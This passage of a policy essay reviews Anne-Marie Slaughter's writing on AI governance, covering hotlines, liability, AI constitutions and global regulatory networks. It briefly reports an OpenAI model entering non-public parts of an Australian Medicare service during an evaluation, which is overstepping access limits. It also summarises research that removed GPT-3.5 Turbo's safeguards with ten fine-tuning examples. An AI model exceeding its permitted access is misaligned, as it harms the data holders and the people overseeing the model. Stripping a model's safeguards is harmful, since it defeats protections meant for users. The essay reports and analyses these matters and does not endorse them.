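Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The two countries can evidently talk about accidents while they compete over hardware, but the competition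 gives each a reason to hide weaknesses that a useful warning might reveal.

A government can use the hotline to warn only of incidents it knows about, and it may have to learn of AI incidents from companies, a problem that had no close equivalent in 1963. EconoTimes mentions a June 2026 case in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients. Had the service been Chinese, Washington might have been unable to warn Beijing until OpenAI noticed and reported the intrusion. An incident channel between states therefore depends on companies having a duty to report incidents quickly. LaForge and colleagues call for more transparency from companies, but they do not connect it to the hotline.

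### Three layers of accountability

They picture accountability for AI as a stack. The bottom layer is transparency, which includes plain-language disclosures about AI products and better data on their effects, such as data that insurers could use to price risk. Above it are voluntary standards, public pressure and other measures that make carelessness hurt a company's reputation. The top layer is binding liability, which courts enforce.

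In 2019 Slaughter and Chehadé called top-down law a last resort. The 2024 paper asks policymakers to strengthen every layer and says they should "absolutely" avoid a blanket liability shield for AI. This is a real shift towards law, but the paper has 18 authors, so it is hard to say whose views it reflects. Allison Stanger, one of the co-authors, and Jaron Lanier had recently argued in Wired for deleting the central 26 words of Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. The paper cites their article.

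The paper overstates the gap in the law when it says a company is not held liable if its model harms someone. Negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws already existed, but it was mostly unclear how courts would apply them to AI. The European Union has since removed some of the doubt by revising its product-liability directive to cover software, including AI. The new rules are due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

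American states have begun to test the older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI". They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints include claims that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

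These are still allegations, but the suits support the argument against a shield. LaForge and colleagues expected courts to "feel out boundaries as a technology progresses", and a blanket shield could have stopped that process at the start. That process is also slow. Florida sued three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and a judgment may concern models that OpenAI has long since replaced. Liability is therefore a weak answer to the paper's own complaint that law lags behind technology, except where fear of a future judgment makes companies careful now.

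It is also a weak answer to dispersed harms. Courts work best when a lawyer can point to an injured person and show what caused the injury. Attorneys general have an advantage because they can act for the public without waiting for a victim who can afford to sue. But the injuries in the October complaints are mostly acute. Proving that a chatbot made a state's voters slightly more polarised would be far harder, and it is not obvious which law that would break.

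A partial liability shield is also harder to judge than a blanket one. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect AI developers from some civil suits if they published technical information about their models. The bill would weaken the paper's top layer somewhat to strengthen the bottom one. The authors say policymakers should not weaken any layer, so they would presumably object. But they do not say how much transparency is worth, or what to do if a legislature will pass only one of the two.

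### Democratic AI

The accountability layers act on a company from outside, but Slaughter has also considered restraints inside the technology. In September 2024, Project Syndicate asked her in *Anne-Marie Slaughter Says More…* how digital services could uphold democratic values. She suggested requiring AI to include a built-in "constitution" and named Anthropic as the company demonstrating the idea.

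An *AI constitution* is a written set of values and rules that a developer trains a model to follow. In the method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles, then learned from the rewrites. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and those comparisons guided further training.

Slaughter asks whether such a constitution could include these democratic values:

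- checks and balances
- privacy and transparency
- the imperative of maximising the common good
- a say for the people whom a decision affects
- the regular rotation of power

She asks whether the resulting "democratic AI" could offset "autocratic AI", her term for systems whose makers put particular governments first. She raises all this as questions in a few short paragraphs, so it is more a suggestion than a worked-out proposal.

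The values on her list differ widely in kind. A model can respect privacy by declining to compile a file on somebody's neighbour. Giving affected people a say depends on who writes the model's constitution. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an experimental model. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from that project to the constitution of its Claude models, but the company decided what to keep. Checks and balances and the rotation of power describe relations between institutions, so the most a single model can do is refuse to help someone who wants to break them.

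Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 calls for that refusal, telling Claude not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The reasoning is that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. An AI that does the work of those soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle unless it, too, can refuse. This is close to Slaughter's view that part of the test of democratic AI would be "which constraints on power are built into it".

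Under the same document, Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not deceive its legitimate overseers, sabotage their work or resist retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for these limits. Nobody can yet verify that a model's values are sound, so it is hard to tell a model that resists its developer for good reasons from one that does so for bad reasons. But the limits also mean that the constitution cannot stop Anthropic from rewriting it. Anthropic drafts the text, interprets it and runs the training, whereas a national constitution restrains a government largely because courts, legislators and voters can enforce it against the government's wishes. Anthropic also notes that the document covers its mainstream models and that some specialised ones do not fully fit it.

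Control over training is also decisive in practice. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than a dollar. A state that runs its own copy of a model could remove its democratic values in the same way, or write different ones from the start. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a developer can use the technique Slaughter admires to train a model to follow that instruction.

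Some cases also fall between democratic and autocratic AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An elected government wrote those standards, and they serve its own idea of what a model should say. The contrast also leaves out AI that serves a company's interests, which is odd given the strong concern about corporate power in the paper of five months earlier.

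An internal constitution can still restrain the company that owns the model to some extent. If the model refuses an order, the company has to retrain it, which takes time and involves engineers who may object or tell outsiders. Publishing the constitution helps more, because outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with the text, and a company that secretly departs from it risks being sued for deceiving its customers. The states suing OpenAI similarly allege that the company's public account of its product was false. Slaughter did say that one possibility would be to "require" constitutions, which implies a law and someone to enforce it. Her idea is much stronger in that form, but it would then be the regulator and the courts that restrained the company.

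### Human intelligence and family life

Two other pieces are about what AI should leave to people. "The Rise of AI Forces Us to Reinterpret Our Human Intelligence" appeared in the Financial Times on 24 July 2023. In "Can AI Improve Family Life?", written in May 2024 and reprinted by Diplomatic Courier, Slaughter and Avni Patel Thompson argue that the debate about AI has overlooked families.

Slaughter and Patel Thompson want an AI assistant to take over the busywork of care so that families have more time together. They compare this work to an iceberg because most of it is hidden. Software can already turn a football coach's email into calendar entries, but a parent also has to find the pitch, note the colour of the shirts and remember whose turn it is to bring snacks. If both parents are busy on the day of a match, the assistant should find them a time to talk, because it matters to a child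 that someone comes. They support their case with the claim that families make up 89% of American households, well above the Census Bureau's figure of roughly two-thirds.

Patel Thompson founded Milo, a company that sells an AI assistant for families, as disclosed in the column's author note. The column therefore argues for a product like hers. This does not make the argument wrong, and her experience probably improves the football example, but her commercial interest may help explain the column's omissions. Slaughter and Patel Thompson write that the knowledge such an assistant needs is largely in parents' heads, and that developers would have to collect "the specialized practices of an intimate world" to train it. They ask for care in collecting this material but do not say who would own it, whether a family could have it deleted, or who would be liable if the assistant failed to send someone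 to pick up a child.

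## Reactions to the columns and competing proposals

### Reprints and replies

Slaughter's columns on digital governance reached readers in several countries. Social Europe, an online politics magazine, reprinted Slaughter and Chehadé's 2019 column. Médias24, a Moroccan news site, carried their Pugwash column two days after it first appeared, and the Geneva Observer also ran it. Reprints mainly show that editors expected readers to be interested. They are weak evidence that the editors agreed with the columns, and they don't show whether any government did.

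The Carnegie Council's *Project Syndicate* (2023), a short notice of the Pugwash column, says the column highlighted the Council's Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative as one of the main projects pushing for AI governance. Slaughter and Chehadé name the initiative only once, as the source of the proposal for a Global AI Observatory. The notice doesn't discuss their argument, and the Council had an obvious reason to publicise the mention.

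Nobody appears to have published a reply to either column by name. Chehadé's 2024 article develops the Pugwash idea, but he was promoting his own proposal. Pugwash held a meeting on AI three years after the column, on a narrower subject.

Specialists in AI governance seem not to have used her columns. Roberts, Hine and colleagues do not cite her in any of the 58 notes to *Global AI governance* (2024). *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank separate from the Carnegie Council, does not cite her in its 193 notes either. It does cite Ho and colleagues and the Carnegie Council's initiative, the two main sources for the Pugwash column's proposals on AI.

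*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, shares some of her vocabulary. It argues that top-down regulation may suit AI poorly because AI is complex, moves fast and will affect everyone. But writers on cities and public administration used the word "co-governance" long before 2019, so the overlap is not a sign of her influence.

### One regulator or several institutions

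Other writers have discussed the same question without addressing Slaughter, and most of them also reject a single world regulator. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) take a position very like hers in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings commentary. They want a "distributed network of networks", because a system with many centres can adapt quickly and keeps working when one of them fails. Kerry took part in ICANN's separation from the US government, first as an official and later as a lawyer.

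Kerry and colleagues also give an example of speed, which the 2019 column lacked. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In 2023 the G7, chaired by Japan, started work on rules for such models, while the White House obtained voluntary commitments from the main developers. Those commitments became the basis for a G7 code of conduct at the end of October. About 50 other governments have since joined a group that supports the code, and in 2024 the OECD finished a system for companies to report on how they apply it.

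Eleven months from product to international code is fast by diplomatic standards. But the code is voluntary, and governments can agree to a text and then do little about it. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, yet Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice. The G7 example therefore shows that networks can write norms quickly, but Slaughter also needs governments to act on them.

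Kerry and colleagues disagree with Slaughter about how to build the network. Slaughter and Chehadé want a hub to stop groups from duplicating work, while Kerry and colleagues welcome some duplication as a natural experiment in which some efforts succeed and others fail. Slaughter and Chehadé also want the regulatory network to be as inclusive as possible. Kerry and colleagues would start with a few like-minded countries and expand from there, since small groups agree faster and the G7 countries have jurisdiction over many of the AI companies. They see ICANN as a model but also as a warning. AI raises far more questions of public policy than internet addresses do, so they think policymakers need a larger part in governing it. They also think it is too early to consolidate AI governance, whereas the Pugwash column asks for a hierarchical institution on top of the networks.

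The Carnegie Endowment's paper predicts a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the rest. AI needs progress in several areas at once, the right members vary by subject, and voluntary agreements can begin where a treaty is not possible. The paper divides the work into nearly the same four functions as the 2023 column. It is more useful on geopolitical risk, for which Slaughter and Chehadé named no institution. It suggests that states begin with codes of conduct, voluntary export controls and exchanges of information about military AI. It also suggests that a crisis-response system may be easier to agree on than a treaty.

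The paper also acknowledges that a government that dislikes one institution can turn to another or set up a rival, a drawback the column does not mention. Slaughter and Chehadé's hub might reduce the confusion, but without authority over its members, it could not stop the United States or China from leaving.

Roberts and colleagues are more sceptical of new institutions. They argue that governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency when there was a consensus that nuclear weapons threatened human existence, and that the IPCC grew out of decades of scientific cooperation. In their view, AI has no comparable consensus or history of cooperation, and new bodies could fragment its governance further. They would rather strengthen existing institutions, with the OECD providing expert guidance for now, ideally at the G20's request.

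This contradicts the Pugwash column on both the Observatory and the hierarchical body. Events have gone partly against Roberts and colleagues on the Observatory, because the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025, but they have so far been right about the hierarchical body.

Countries can interpret a loosely worded norm in very different ways. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but the EU has moved to ban some uses of facial recognition in the name of fairness, while China has permitted systems that recognise people's ethnicity. The guidelines that Slaughter and Chehadé attach to each norm would leave less room for such differences, but would probably also make the norms harder to agree on.

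Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects a global regulator because, he argues, no major power will promise to hold back its own capabilities while its rivals advance theirs. He would have non-governmental bodies coordinate national policies and organize discussions of risk, relying heavily on informal rules.

Thierer's proposal is close to the 2019 column, which is a little awkward for Slaughter. He dismisses pauses in AI development as futile and wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities, so if he could accept most of the 2019 design, it may not restrain developers much. Slaughter and Chehadé departed from this view in 2023, when they called for a hierarchical institution.

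Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, sounds the most favourable to a central authority. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), he argues that neither technology companies nor the US government can govern AI alone. Start-ups already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap and increasingly competitive, so a rule that binds only American developers leaves customers with an alternative. This is a better argument for international action than Slaughter's analogy with the internet, because it identifies how a national rule would fail. But Bremmer asks governments to monitor AI, warn one another and prevent harmful uses without naming a body to do it, so it is unclear who could enforce the rules against a developer in California or Hangzhou.

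### Who answers for a network

An older debate about Slaughter's work concerns accountability. Kenneth Anderson reviewed *A New World Order* for the Harvard Law Review in 2005, in *Squaring the Circle?*, and described a dilemma between global governance and sovereignty. Countries need common rules for common problems, but a self-governing people wants its own representatives to make its rules. Slaughter hoped that networks of national officials could satisfy both demands, since each official still works for a government at home. Anderson found the idea ingenious but concluded that it "privileges global networks over democratic sovereignty".

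The Basel Committee illustrates the difficulty. A parliament can refuse to apply one of the committee's capital standards for banks. But by the time it votes, its country's supervisors have agreed on the text with their foreign counterparts and banks abroad are preparing to comply, so refusing is hard.

Networks can also favour the powerful. Until 2009, the committee's members came from 13 mostly rich countries, although more than 100 countries had adopted its 1988 standard. Brazil, China and India gained seats only after the financial crisis. AI's voluntary code likewise began with the G7 and spread to governments that had not drafted it. When many forums share the work, a company the size of Google can send someone to all of them, but Roberts and colleagues add that civic groups with little money may be unable to take part.

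In Opinio Juris' *The On-Going Debate Over Transnational Governmental Regulatory Networks, Global Governance, and Legitimacy* (2009), Anderson stood by his earlier criticism that such networks offer global governance without actual global governance, but thought he should be clearer about their virtues. Another reviewer, András Sajó, expected network governance to improve the world, especially if networks allowed wider participation and became more accountable, according to an extract on the bookseller Powell's website.

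Slaughter had herself addressed how to make government networks publicly accountable in her article *Disaggregated Sovereignty*. It begins with a remark by Paul Martin, a former Canadian finance minister, that only governments, not multinational corporations, have the authority that political accountability confers.

She returned to the subject in 2021, though without discussing AI, in *Networked Planetary Governance*, an interview with Gilman and Blake for the magazine Noema. She told them that institutions need "both function and legitimacy". They have to solve problems, which gives even a private body like the Gates Foundation what she called "output legitimacy". But she said cities and international organisations also need legal recognition from national governments, because states are still the best representatives of large communities. When Blake asked how networks can gain legitimacy,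 Slaughter pointed to cities, which are big enough to matter and close to their residents.

Her main example of function, the Financial Stability Board, is weaker than it sounds. She told Gilman and Blake that the world would not have got through the 2008 financial crisis without the Board, but the G20 created it in April 2009. A looser forum preceded it, but central banks and finance ministries did most of the rescuing with public money. When Gilman asked whether some central institution would have to enforce decisions, she compared that model to Newtonian physics and called current thinking about governance outdated. Two years later, she and Chehadé wrote that AI still needed a hierarchical institution.

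Her reply is reasonable for a network of officials or mayors, whom voters can eventually remove, but much weaker for a network that includes the companies it is supposed to govern. People can see whether a vaccine programme delivers vaccines, but they would find it much harder to see whether a network is keeping AI models safe. The developers also hold most of the evidence, so "output legitimacy" would depend on the word of the companies under supervision.

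Recognition by states does not fix this, because a government can formally approve rules that companies largely shaped. Elected governments approved the G7 code, for example, so it does fairly well on Slaughter's test of formal legitimacy. But it started from commitments that developers had been willing to make to the White House, and nobody knows what the governments would have demanded otherwise. Some governments may also be too weak to resist company pressure. The New Republic's *Anne-Marie Slaughter Tries to Make Sense of the New Global Order*, a review of *The Chessboard and the Web*, cites her observation that ExxonMobil has as much influence in some nations as any government.

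Banks won favourable terms from the Basel Committee without sitting on it. Its 2004 rules let large banks use their own models to estimate the risks they had to hold capital against. In 2017, after the financial crisis, the committee limited how far those models could lower the capital a bank had to hold.

The Partnership on AI is a closer parallel to digital co-governance. Technology companies, civic groups and academics set it up in 2016 to develop guidance and inform public policy. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in 2020 after concluding that the Partnership had failed to influence its member companies' attitudes. Roberts and colleagues see this as a general problem, since companies have the least to gain from strict protections. Slaughter and Chehadé offer nothing that would have prevented Access Now's resignation, though one resignation does not prove that such a network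 must fail.

Leaving the companies out would not work either. According to the Carnegie Endowment's paper, even a scientific panel would need access to their newest models and might need many of their employees as authors. How much the companies should be allowed to decide is a harder question. In the International Labour Organization, which is cited in the paper as a model, each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, so employers have a quarter of the votes. An AI network could seat developers on similar terms, or let them give evidence and comment on drafts without voting. Chehadé leaned the same way in 2024 with his plan for a conference of independent scientists. Either arrangement would give up some of the equality among peers that Slaughter and Chehadé admire in the internet's institutions, and probably some speed.

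People outside the network also need a way to challenge it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public should be able to collectively contest decisions that do not serve its interests. Slaughter and Chehadé describe no way for shoppers harmed by a norm on facial recognition to get it changed, other than persuading a legislature to step in.
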